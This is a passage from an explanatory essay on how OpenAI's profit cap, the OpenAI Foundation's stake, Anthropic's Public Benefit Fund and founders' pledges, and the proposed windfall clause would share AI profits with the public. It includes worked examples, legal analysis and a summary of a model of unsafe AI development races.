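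A cap that rose 20% a year would double in less than four years and be about six times as high after ten. If profits grew more slowly than the cap, the nonprofit might never receive any money.

### The shares and warrant that replaced it

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if certain conditions are met. OpenAI said the Foundation would receive significant additional shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, but it did not say how many.

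The Foundation's tax filing allows a rough estimate of the warrant's minimum size. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. If the equity was still 26% of the company, the whole company was worth about $540 billion. The rights are presumably the warrant. A right to receive shares cannot be worth more than the shares, so the warrant should cover at least 5% of the company if the valuation is sound. It could cover much more, since a right that may never pay out is worth less than the shares it covers.

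The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then, because OpenAI has kept selling new shares. If new investors received a seventh of the company, a 26% stake would shrink to about 22%. The stake can still rise in value, because the company also has the new investors' money and may have become more valuable. The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on its percentage.

In a May 2025 letter, Sam Altman defended the change by arguing that a capped-profit structure made sense when it looked as if one AGI developer might dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition does make enormous profits less likely, so a right to those profits is worth less to the nonprofit. But for the same reason, investors should have minded the cap less, and SoftBank still made removing it a condition of new funding. Investors may have disliked the complexity or wanted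 a company that could more easily go public. Even so, their insistence is some evidence that they thought profits above the cap were a real possibility.

### Comparing the cap with the shares

As a simplified example, suppose the capped claims of all investors and employees total $1 trillion, and the company eventually has a total value of *V* to distribute. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets *V* minus $1 trillion, or nothing if *V* is smaller than that. As a shareholder, it gets 0.26 × *V*. The nonprofit therefore gets more as a shareholder if *V* is below about $1.35 trillion ($1 trillion divided by 0.74), and less if *V* is above that.

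| Total value | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1 trillion is only an illustration, but with any other total the two still break even at a value 35% above it.

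The warrant would narrow the gap at the highest valuations, but only a very large one would close it. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would need to own 90% of it to match what it would have received under the cap. A warrant for 5% would bring its stake to 31%, or $3.1 trillion.

Which arrangement is worth more depends on how likely extreme profits are. If OpenAI ends up worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion, the cap gives the nonprofit more on average if the chance of $10 trillion is above about 2%, where both arrangements are worth roughly $180 billion. Someone who took OpenAI's original hopes for AGI seriously would have put the chance higher.

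The average payout isn't all that matters to a charity. With the cap, it would have a 98% chance of getting nothing and a 2% chance of getting $9 trillion, which it would struggle to spend well. With shares, it is sure of at least $130 billion and can sell some of them now to pay for medical research, whereas it might have had to wait decades for investors to reach their caps.

The comparison also changes if the cap rises. A $1 trillion cap that grew by 20% a year would reach about $6.2 trillion after ten years, leaving the nonprofit $3.8 trillion from a $10 trillion company. After 11 years the nonprofit would receive slightly less than it would with 26% of the shares, and after 13 years it would receive nothing. So OpenAI promised the public far more under the cap it announced in 2019 than the Foundation's shares provide, but that may not be true of the cap that reportedly existed by 2025.

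New investors reduce the nonprofit's portion under both arrangements. Under the profit cap, they are paid before the nonprofit, and when the nonprofit holds shares instead, they reduce the percentage it owns.

### Who wants to gamble

The cap also changed who would gain from taking a large risk. Suppose OpenAI can choose between two strategies. The cautious one would make it worth $1.5 trillion for certain. The reckless one has a 20% chance of making it worth $10 trillion and an 80% chance of leaving it worthless. The table gives the average amount each group would receive, again assuming $1 trillion of capped claims.

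| | Cautious strategy | Reckless strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capped investors and employees | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| Nonprofit under the cap | $500 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Investors and employees with 74% of the shares | $1.11 trillion | $1.48 trillion |
| Foundation with 26% of the shares | $390 billion | $520 billion |

Capped investors strongly prefer caution because, like the bank, they would suffer most of the losses if the company failed but would not share in the extra gains. Once they hold ordinary shares, they do better on average by taking big risks. Removing the cap therefore restored investors' appetite for extreme profits, which the cap was supposed to restrain.

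The cap shifted that appetite to the nonprofit, which would gain more than anyone from the reckless strategy. Its directors could not keep the money, but they could tell themselves that $9 trillion would end extreme poverty and cure many diseases. The arrangement was safe only if they cared about the danger to the public as well as the money, as their duty to the mission required.

The profit cap gave the nonprofit better incentives when profits were lower. It received nothing until profits passed $1 trillion, so below that level it could block a profitable product without losing any money for charity. Now that the Foundation owns shares, its directors have a modest reason to favor profit in every decision. The cap would have given them a very strong reason to do so, but only in a few decisions.

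Investors and employees were entitled to all of their returns up to their caps. A first-round investor who had made ten times her money had as much reason to push for growth as a shareholder in any other company. The cap could have restrained her only as her returns approached it, and OpenAI removed it long before then. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. In 2019, the cap helped persuade donors, recruits and the public and cost investors almost nothing, but it became an obstacle when the company seemed likely to succeed.

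### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Almost all of its wealth is on paper. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot.

The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations that year, an average of roughly $200,000 each. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also reports the $41 million figure. Most of the money seems to have gone to nonprofits and community groups through the People-First AI Fund, a $50 million program that OpenAI set up before the restructuring.

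The grants came to about 25 cents for every $1,000 of the OpenAI Foundation's year-end assets. US tax law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the Foundation because it is not classed as a private foundation, and its agreement with California doesn't set a minimum either.

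The Foundation received its shares only two months before the end of 2025, so it would be unfair to judge it on that year alone. Its plans for 2026 were much larger. In March it announced plans to put at least $1 billion within a year into medicine and the life sciences, AI's effects on work and the economy, AI resilience (protecting society against risks from AI), and community programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Spending $1 billion would use only about 0.6% of what the Foundation owned at the end of 2025.

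When it restructured, OpenAI also announced that the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. Spending that amount at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

The OpenAI Foundation has some good reasons to spend slowly. A charity that suddenly has to spend billions can waste much of it, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. If the Foundation believes that OpenAI will grow quickly, it may also be able to give away more by waiting. But $1 billion is less than 1% of its stake, and it could probably sell that much without much trouble. A charity can also use the hope of a higher share price as a reason to put off spending forever, and the people who might have benefited from a grant in 2026 cannot sue to make it spend sooner.

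The Foundation's board decides who receives the money. Nine of its 11 directors also help run OpenAI's business, so they may find it awkward to fund work that would embarrass the company, such as independent research on the harm its products do. The known terms of the shares don't rule out such grants.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Eight days before it published its prospectus, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, provided stockholders approved (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above "a set baseline".

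Anthropic explained that much of its work for the public, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, also has commercial value and therefore belongs inside the company. The fund would pay for work that might not have commercial value. Anthropic said the fund could make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The company had already committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on the economy.

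Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post, cites the November 10 filing, in which Anthropic expected to have about 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the public sale. The initial gift of 5% would be worth $54 billion based on that count and the final price of $83, or $75 billion based on the widely reported valuation of $1.5 trillion. Part of the gap comes from shares that Anthropic has promised to employees but not yet issued. It is unclear whether "5% of Anthropic's shares" includes them.

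Lise Buyer, who advises companies on going public, told CNBC that the announcement was "beneficial from an image perspective" when AI is changing the job market. She also considered it a necessary step before the share sale, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026). Announcing the plan before the sale let buyers of the new shares take it into account when deciding what to pay.

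Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. That would put them beyond the company's control, but $75 billion divided among everyone on earth is about $9 each. In April, OpenAI had proposed something closer to Musk's idea, a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and could pay the returns to citizens. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI left the financing to be worked out.

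### How quickly the fund could grow

*Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, points out that the rule about adding 2% can be read in two ways. The steps might compound, with each 50% rise starting from the level of the last one. The thresholds would then be 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline, and so on. Or each step might be half of the original baseline, which would put the thresholds at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on.

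The choice makes little difference at first but a very large one later. The table assumes the board adds the full 2% at every step.

| Company's value, as a multiple of the baseline | Fund's total stake if steps compound | Fund's total stake if they do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |

If the 50% steps compound, a tenfold rise contains five complete steps, because five multiply the baseline by about 7.6 and six by about 11.4. Those five steps add 10 percentage points to the original 5%. If each step is instead 50% of the baseline, a tenfold rise is a 900% increase, which contains 18 steps and adds 36 percentage points.

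Anthropic probably means the steps to compound, because otherwise the company's growth would eventually make the other shareholders slightly poorer. At 12 times the baseline, the fund would have 49% of the shares, and the other shareholders' combined stake would be worth 6.12 times the baseline. At 13 times, the fund would have 53%, and the others' stake would be worth 6.11 times the baseline.

The two versions also affect investors' incentives very differently. During a tenfold rise in value, the other shareholders would keep about 84 cents of each extra dollar if the steps compounded and 55 cents if they did not. Even 55 cents would give them a strong reason to want more profit, whereas an investor who had reached the limit under OpenAI's cap kept none of any further profit.

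The baseline matters just as much. If it is the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in its last private funding round, the company's value had risen by 81% to $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading, and the board could add 2%, worth $35 billion. If the baseline is the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering price, the company had not reached the first step. If Anthropic chose $3 trillion, the fund would stay at 5% until the company was worth $4.5 trillion.

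Anthropic did not disclose the baseline in October. It promised to publish the fund's governance and valuation milestones "in the coming months" and to report on progress in a public benefit report.

Even with a clear baseline, the extra shares would not be a firm promise, because the board can decide not to add them. If the company's value rose tenfold and the steps compounded, two-thirds of the fund's 15% would come from these optional additions. If the company were worth $15 trillion, the additions would be worth $1.5 trillion, which would give shareholders a reason to oppose them. Directors who wanted to put them off could cite the need for computing power, as they could with any other public benefit.

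The directors' independence from ordinary investors may help here, because a board chosen by the trustees and the founders could add the shares even if most investors objected. But it would be hard to force the board to do so, because courts review the balancing duty leniently.

### A fund that Anthropic owns

Anthropic plans to make the fund a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. This matters more than the percentage, because a company still indirectly owns the shares that its subsidiary holds.

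If Anthropic had 100 shares, with outside shareholders owning 95 and the fund owning five, the outside shareholders would still indirectly own everything, because Anthropic owns the fund. They would lose money only when the fund gave some of its shares away, or sold them and gave away the proceeds. Until then, the public would own nothing, though there would be a plan for it to receive something.

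The owner of an LLC can usually change its rules, replace its managers or close it and take back its assets. Anthropic could limit its freedom to do this, for instance by requiring the trustees' consent for changes or by signing a contract with an independent charity. It announced no such limit in October. Its one firm restriction was that none of the fund's Anthropic equity would go to lobbying or political giving.

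The OpenAI Foundation is a separate charity and owns its shares outright. If OpenAI's business tried to take the shares back, the Foundation or an attorney general could sue. Having "public benefit" in its name would not by itself give Anthropic's fund the same protection.

Anthropic chose an LLC for its flexibility. A US charity can give money to individuals only if that serves a charitable purpose, such as relieving poverty. A charity might therefore have trouble compensating well-paid programmers who lost their jobs to AI, whereas an LLC could pay them, invest in a business that retrained them, or make an ordinary donation. Since nobody knows whom AI will harm most, there is a case for keeping these options open.

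The same flexibility makes it harder for the public to tell whether the money is doing any good. LLCs have to disclose less than charitable foundations. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess. For example, Anthropic could pay for AI training and describe it as help for workers, even if the training mostly created new customers for its own models.

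On October 26, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) still described the fund's recipients and governance as undecided and stockholder approval as required. The vote's form affects how much it would show about investors' support. Before the public sale, the founders, employees and earlier investors held the votes. Since then, the founders have controlled the general vote, so if the question went to that vote, they could approve the fund without any outside investor's support.

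### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Its new public benefit fund accounts for a quarter of that, and the rest comes from its founders, its employees and its own matching of employees' gifts. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the total without a full breakdown. The seven founders own about 9% of the company and have promised to give away 80% of that, so their part should be about 7%. That leaves about 8% for the employees' gifts and the company's matching.

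| Source | Approximate share of the company | Who owns the shares before the gift | Who chooses the recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | An LLC owned by Anthropic | Undecided in late October 2026 |
| Founders' pledge | 7% | The founders | The founders, as far as is known |
| Employees' gifts and Anthropic's matching | 8% | Employees and Anthropic | Probably the employees, for the most part |

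At the offering price, the founders' pledge was worth around $110 billion, more than the fund. Fortune (2026) describes it as a promise to donate 80% of their wealth, while Reuters describes it as 80% of their equity. The difference could matter if a founder sold his shares and invested the money elsewhere. Neither version includes a deadline.

The pledge is probably not enforceable. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has relied on it, for instance by starting to build a hospital wing. A general promise to give to good causes names no charity that could sue. An attorney general would also have little basis for enforcing it, because the shares remain the founders' private property until they give them away. The Giving Pledge, the best-known promise of this kind among billionaires, is explicitly a moral commitment rather than a legal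 contract.

Anthropic's founders have some reasons to keep their word. All seven made the promise publicly, so anyone who broke it would stand out if the others gave. Donating shares that have risen greatly in value also avoids the tax on selling them. And unlike many founders of other companies, they could give away their shares without losing control.

None of this gives the public a say in where the money goes. Seven people could decide how to spend more than $100 billion, and they might choose causes that most people consider unimportant. They could also give the shares to foundations they run, in which case they could no longer spend the money on themselves but would still direct it for decades.

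The employees' program has a stronger legal basis. About half of Anthropic's employees take part by pledging shares, which the company matches. In its early job advertisements, Anthropic offered to match gifts three to one on up to half of an employee's shares. An employee with 10,000 shares could give 5,000 and the company would add 15,000, so charities would receive 20,000, twice the employee's original grant.

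An employee who accepted a job partly because of this offer could probably sue if Anthropic refused to match her gift. She has a contract with the company and a specific number of shares to cite, while an unemployed worker hoping for help from the Public Benefit Fund would have neither. Once a charity has received the shares, neither she nor Anthropic can normally take them back.

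## The windfall clause, a promise to give away extreme profits

Anthropic's founders have promised most of their wealth to good causes, but they have not signed anything a charity could enforce. A windfall clause would put a similar promise by the company itself into a contract. The company would agree, with a charity or fund that distributes the money, to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever became extremely large.

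*Windfall Clause*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues then developed it into a detailed proposal at Oxford University. OpenAI helped pay for their research and employed O'Keefe, the lead author, when the full report came out in 2020.

No AI developer, including OpenAI, is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. Developers are considering other ways to share their gains, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*. The nearest equivalents have been OpenAI's profit cap, which it has since removed, and Anthropic's plan to add shares to its fund as the company's value rises. Anthropic's board can decline to add the shares.

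### How much a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues offer an illustrative schedule. It works like income tax brackets, but the brackets are based on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a percentage of world output. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its current level.

| Profit as a percentage of world output | Profit in dollars | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
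| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with an annual profit of $3 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion. It would owe 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1.8 trillion, or $360 billion. The total is $370.8 billion, about 12% of its profit.

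| Annual profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12% |
| $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% |

A company could therefore earn $1 trillion in a year and give away less than 1% of it. Large American companies typically give about that share to charity already. If AI makes a few companies very rich but their profits stay below that level, this schedule would require them to give away little.

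The brackets rise with world output because a profit that is enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. In 2018, when world output was $85.8 trillion, a company with a $3 trillion profit would have owed about $436 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% bracket so that companies would get used to paying while the sums were small. Early payments would also make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant the contract to be binding. In 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach that bracket. Alphabet, which owns Google, now earns enough too, and would already owe 1% of its profit above $120 billion if it had signed.

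The report leaves open who should receive the money. Experts could spend it on the most effective projects they could find, or a trust could divide it equally among everyone alive. An equal division of $371 billion would give each person about $45 a year. The report also suggests a "contract plaintiff", an outside party with a contractual right to sue the fund's managers if they misuse the money. The fund itself would have to sue a company that refused to pay.

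### Why a company might sign

A company that signs gets the goodwill immediately and pays only if it becomes enormously successful. O'Keefe and colleagues expect three main benefits: a better reputation with customers, an advantage in recruiting and less risk of hostile regulation. For the recruiting advantage, they cite a study that found companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. That is only a correlation, and leading AI researchers can earn very high pay wherever they work.

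"The Windfall Clause" estimates the cost for a hypothetical company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. With those earnings, it would owe about $488 billion a year. The estimate reduces each payment by 10% for every year of waiting, because investors value money due in 40 years much less than money due today. The payments have a total present value of about $65 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them costs $649 million in 2010 dollars. That is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead gave in 2015 ($414 million in 2010 dollars), when it was the largest corporate cash donor in the United States.

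The estimate depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and far in the future. If a company instead had a 10% chance of earning $3 trillion a year, starting in ten years, the expected cost of the clause by the same method would be about $129 billion, more than a hundred times the original estimate.

That would be about 7% of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value at the end of its first day of trading. A 10% chance of such profits would also be worth about $1 trillion to shareholders before tax, more than half of that market value. The assumption is therefore optimistic, but not absurd for a company whose leaders expect AI to transform the economy.

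However, a market value above $1 trillion doesn't prove that investors expect a windfall. Steady profits of about $190 billion a year would justify Anthropic's value at the same discount rate, and a company earning that much would owe only about $700 million a year under the clause. Directors who think this outcome is likely could still sign at little cost. But a company that tells investors it may soon do much of the world's work can't easily claim that a share of its extreme profits is worth almost nothing.

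A benefit worth $129 billion would probably have to come from politics rather than recruiting. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the leading AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). For Anthropic shareholders who feared losing half of their $1.75 trillion, a clause costing $129 billion would be worth signing if it lowered the chance of that loss by about 15 percentage points. A promise about distant profits probably wouldn't change politicians' minds that much.

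Signing could even attract unwanted attention, because it might suggest that the company expects to dominate the economy. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that directors should be less willing to sign if they expect a windfall soon, so signing is evidence of modest expectations. The public might not reason that way. In 1946 a mining company in the Belgian Congo that had made huge profits from uranium offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of those profits.

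### Whether directors may sign

US law allows companies to give money to charity if the directors can connect the gift to the company's interests. The modern rule owes much to *A.P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow* (1953), in which New Jersey's highest court upheld a valve maker's gift of $1,500 to Princeton University. The judges accepted that private companies benefit from a healthy society and well-funded universities. It was a friendly suit, in which both sides cared more about getting a ruling than about winning.

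Delaware's Court of Chancery added a limit in *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969). The controlling shareholder of a family company had it donate stock worth $528,000 to a foundation he ran, and his former wife's company sued. The court upheld the gift but said that gifts must be reasonable in size. It treated the maximum charitable deduction in federal tax law, now 10% of a company's taxable income, as a "helpful guide".

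*Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991) suggests the limit is loose. Occidental Petroleum had agreed to pay for a museum to house the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. Shareholders sued and then settled, but other shareholders objected to the settlement. The gift was worth 7% of the company's net income by one side's figures and between 15% and 17% by the other's. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the settlement without deciding which figure was right. Because it was reviewing a settlement, it didn't have to rule directly on whether the gift was lawful.

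A payment of $371 billion on a profit of $3 trillion is above the 10% guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the directors' decision by the clause's expected cost when they signed it. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been worth about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The options were a reasonable gamble when Facebook granted them, even though that sum would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up.

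Delaware courts also usually expect shareholders who object to sue within three years of the signing, and they do not treat each later payment as a new wrong. Courts are reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent party, in this case the charity or fund.

The argument is strong for a start-up with a remote chance of success. It is weaker for a company that signs when the expected cost is $129 billion, because its directors would have to show that they reasonably expected a business benefit of similar size. Even so, O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court struck down a company's gift.

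OpenAI and Anthropic are also in a better legal position than the ordinary corporations in these cases. Because of the balancing duty, their directors could defend the clause as a way to share the gains from AI, even if it never paid for itself. That defense would fit OpenAI's stated benefit particularly well.

### A model of a dangerous race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues that a windfall clause might also make AI development safer. Companies that expect the winner of the AI race to share its profits lose less by coming second, so they have less reason to cut corners on safety to win.

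The model builds on earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has a capability, which determines how fast it can build a transformative AI system, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The company with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that the world avoids disaster. Everyone gets a payoff of zero if there is a disaster.

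If the world avoids disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which the model calls enmity, measures how much a company dislikes losing to a rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster. When companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin *Δ*, the winner chooses a safety level of

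*Δ* / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. A small lead or strong enmity therefore makes the race more dangerous.

The clause requires the winner to give away a share *τ* of the prize. Companies may not value the donation as much as money they keep, so the model gives it an enmity of its own, *d*, which is 0 if they value it fully and 1 if they consider it worthless. For the choice of safety, the clause has the same effect as reducing *e* to

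*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. Without a clause, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose the winner must give away half the prize and *d* is 0.2. Enmity falls to about 0.28 and the chance of disaster to 28%.

| | No clause | Clause that everyone expects the winner to honor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 72% |
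| Winner's average payoff | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Loser's average payoff | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both companies are better off, even though the winner gives away half its prize, because they are much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest.

Bova and colleagues found this result across a wide range of cases. In their main example, two companies decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead, and *e* is 0.5. They gain from promising the entire prize as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4. Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors or they are more evenly matched. The main exception is a company so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway. It has no reason to sign, because it would give up part of its prize without making the world any safer.

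The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company can refuse to sign while the others are bound. In reality, one company's refusal would keep the clause from binding anyone.

Bova and colleagues call the clause "highly credible", but they mean that companies would rarely want to withdraw during the race. They assume that the winner pays. Once a company has won and avoided disaster, the clause can no longer make it safer, and in the example it would get 1 by keeping everything or 0.9 by paying. If everyone expects the winner to keep everything, the chance of avoiding disaster returns to 40%. The researchers acknowledge that a winner might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings. They argue that companies therefore have a strong incentive to find a way to bind themselves, but they do not show that such a way exists.

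### Getting a court to make the company pay

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a rational company would probably break the contract, because if it lost in court, it would usually pay no more than it already owed, plus legal costs.

The post adds that the company might break the contract before it earns a windfall, for example by licensing its most promising technology to another company for a lump sum. The charity would then have to prove how much it had lost. Under English law, the only system the post covers, a court estimates the chance of a future gain but awards nothing if that chance is "remote speculation". A judge might well treat an AI company's chance of earning more than 1% of world output as remote speculation until shortly before it happened.

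A court could instead order the company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English courts generally refuse if money would be an adequate remedy, if the charity gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with a third party that had acted in good faith. The license to another company could therefore prevent a court from ordering specific performance.

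The post suggests several improvements:

- letting a panel of experts, rather than a judge, estimate the chance of a windfall
- stating in the contract that both sides do not consider a windfall to be remote speculation
- having the charity provide something in return
- promising a unique class of shares instead of money, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the charity can't buy elsewhere

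None of these is certain to work. The company would push for skeptics on the panel, and a court might strike out the statement about speculation as a disguised penalty. That statement would also make it harder for directors to defend signing, since their best legal argument is that promising part of a windfall costs very little because a windfall is so unlikely.

Once the company has earned a windfall and published its accounts, the problem is simpler, because anyone can calculate what it owes. Many American courts will also enforce a promise to a charity even if the charity gave nothing in return. But by then the company would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might bribe or threaten judges, lawmakers or witnesses. Their suggestions include making the company pay the charity's legal fees and giving the charity access to any AI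 system that would give the company an advantage in the lawsuit, though a company willing to threaten a judge would probably refuse to hand over the system too.

### Moving or hiding the profits

Companies could also try to remove the windfall from their accounts, most simply by moving profits to a subsidiary or parent company that never signed. The contract can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits. Paying out the money as dividends before settling the debt would generally be illegal, because companies must account for what they owe before they pay shareholders.

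It is harder to stop a company from selling its technology to a buyer that has not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the company would gain nothing by selling. That argument holds only if the windfall is already certain.

Suppose a company's technology has a 4% chance of earning $3 trillion a year forever. At a 10% discount rate, that chance is worth $1.2 trillion. If the company sells the technology for that price and makes no other profit that year, it stays just below the 20% bracket and owes $10.8 billion. If it keeps the technology, the clause has an expected cost of about $148 billion. Selling early would save shareholders well over $100 billion, and the public would have no claim on the buyer's profits.

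A company could also avoid the clause without selling anything, by spending its income on salaries, research and computing power instead of reporting a profit. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on the company's market value, which managers are less likely to hold down because shareholders would object. But the company might then owe billions of dollars in a year when it made no profit.

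### Competitors that refuse to sign

Investors might prefer to fund a company that has not promised to give away extreme profits. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, partly because that preference could help the least public-spirited developer win.

The disadvantage in raising money may be fairly small, however. If the clause reduced the value of a $1.75 trillion company by $129 billion, an investor putting in $30 billion would get about 1.8% of the company rather than 1.7%. Founders would dislike giving up the extra share, but it wouldn't decide which company won the AI race. A clause that took half of all profits above $200 billion would be a much greater disadvantage, but also far more useful to the public.

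The proposed solution is to pay the charity in non-voting shares and let the company sell new investors shares that get paid first. This would protect the company's ability to raise money, but the more it raised this way, the less the charity's shares would be worth.

The authors tentatively think that Chinese developers could sign too. China's company law says companies should "bear social responsibilities", though this is aspirational and not enforceable. The greater difficulty is that an American charity would have to enforce the contract against a company that the Chinese government might want to protect.

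*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, another forum post, argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies. Extreme profits would ordinarily go to shareholders, but under the clause managers might influence where the donations go and so gain power, which could make them more eager to win the race. An independent fund would largely answer this objection, but O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign.

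### Taxes and other outside law

Governments could tax extreme profits instead, and they already do to some extent. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a $3 trillion profit taxed entirely in the United States would raise $630 billion, much more than the clause's $371 billion. A tax also applies to companies that would never have signed a clause, and governments have far more power to collect what they are owed than a charity does.

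The best argument for the clause is that it could help people everywhere. Tax revenue goes mostly to the citizens of the country that collects it, and the richest AI developers are likely to be in countries that are already rich. A worker in Kenya who loses her job to an American AI system has no vote on how Congress spends the company's taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues also think persuading a few companies to sign would be easier than getting governments to agree on a global tax. That seems less plausible now than it did in 2020, because no company is known to have signed in the six years since.

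*The Windfall Clause* does not present the clause as a substitute for taxation. A contract between a company and a charity can't stop a government from taxing the same profits. The paper suggests that a well-designed global tax could replace some of the payments, so that the two together don't take too much from the company. An independent body would decide whether a particular tax qualifies.

Competition law would probably not be a substitute for a windfall clause. In the United States, a company may lawfully hold a monopoly and charge monopoly prices if it did not gain or keep its position by anticompetitive methods. If the cost of computing power and data leads to a few companies dominating AI, they could legally earn enormous profits.

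Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has long argued that people outside a company should be protected mainly by external law, such as taxes, labor rules and environmental regulation. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect companies to restrain themselves at shareholders' expense as long as shareholders alone choose the directors. His argument is persuasive for sharing AI profits, because under a law the most generous company wouldn't have to compete against rivals that keep everything. But relying on law is less reassuring if AI companies become rich enough to shape it before Congress acts. A contract signed early would at least give the public a claim that lobbying couldn't easily remove.

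### A public wealth fund

OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would instead make the public part-owners of the AI economy. The idea comes from a 13-page paper dated April 6, 2026 (Goldman, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026), which also proposed taxes on automation and a four-day week (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning is that if machines do more of the work, more income will go to their owners, so spreading ownership becomes more important than raising wages.

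OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page introducing the paper, calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and they do not commit OpenAI to anything. Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticizes the fund's mechanisms as vague.

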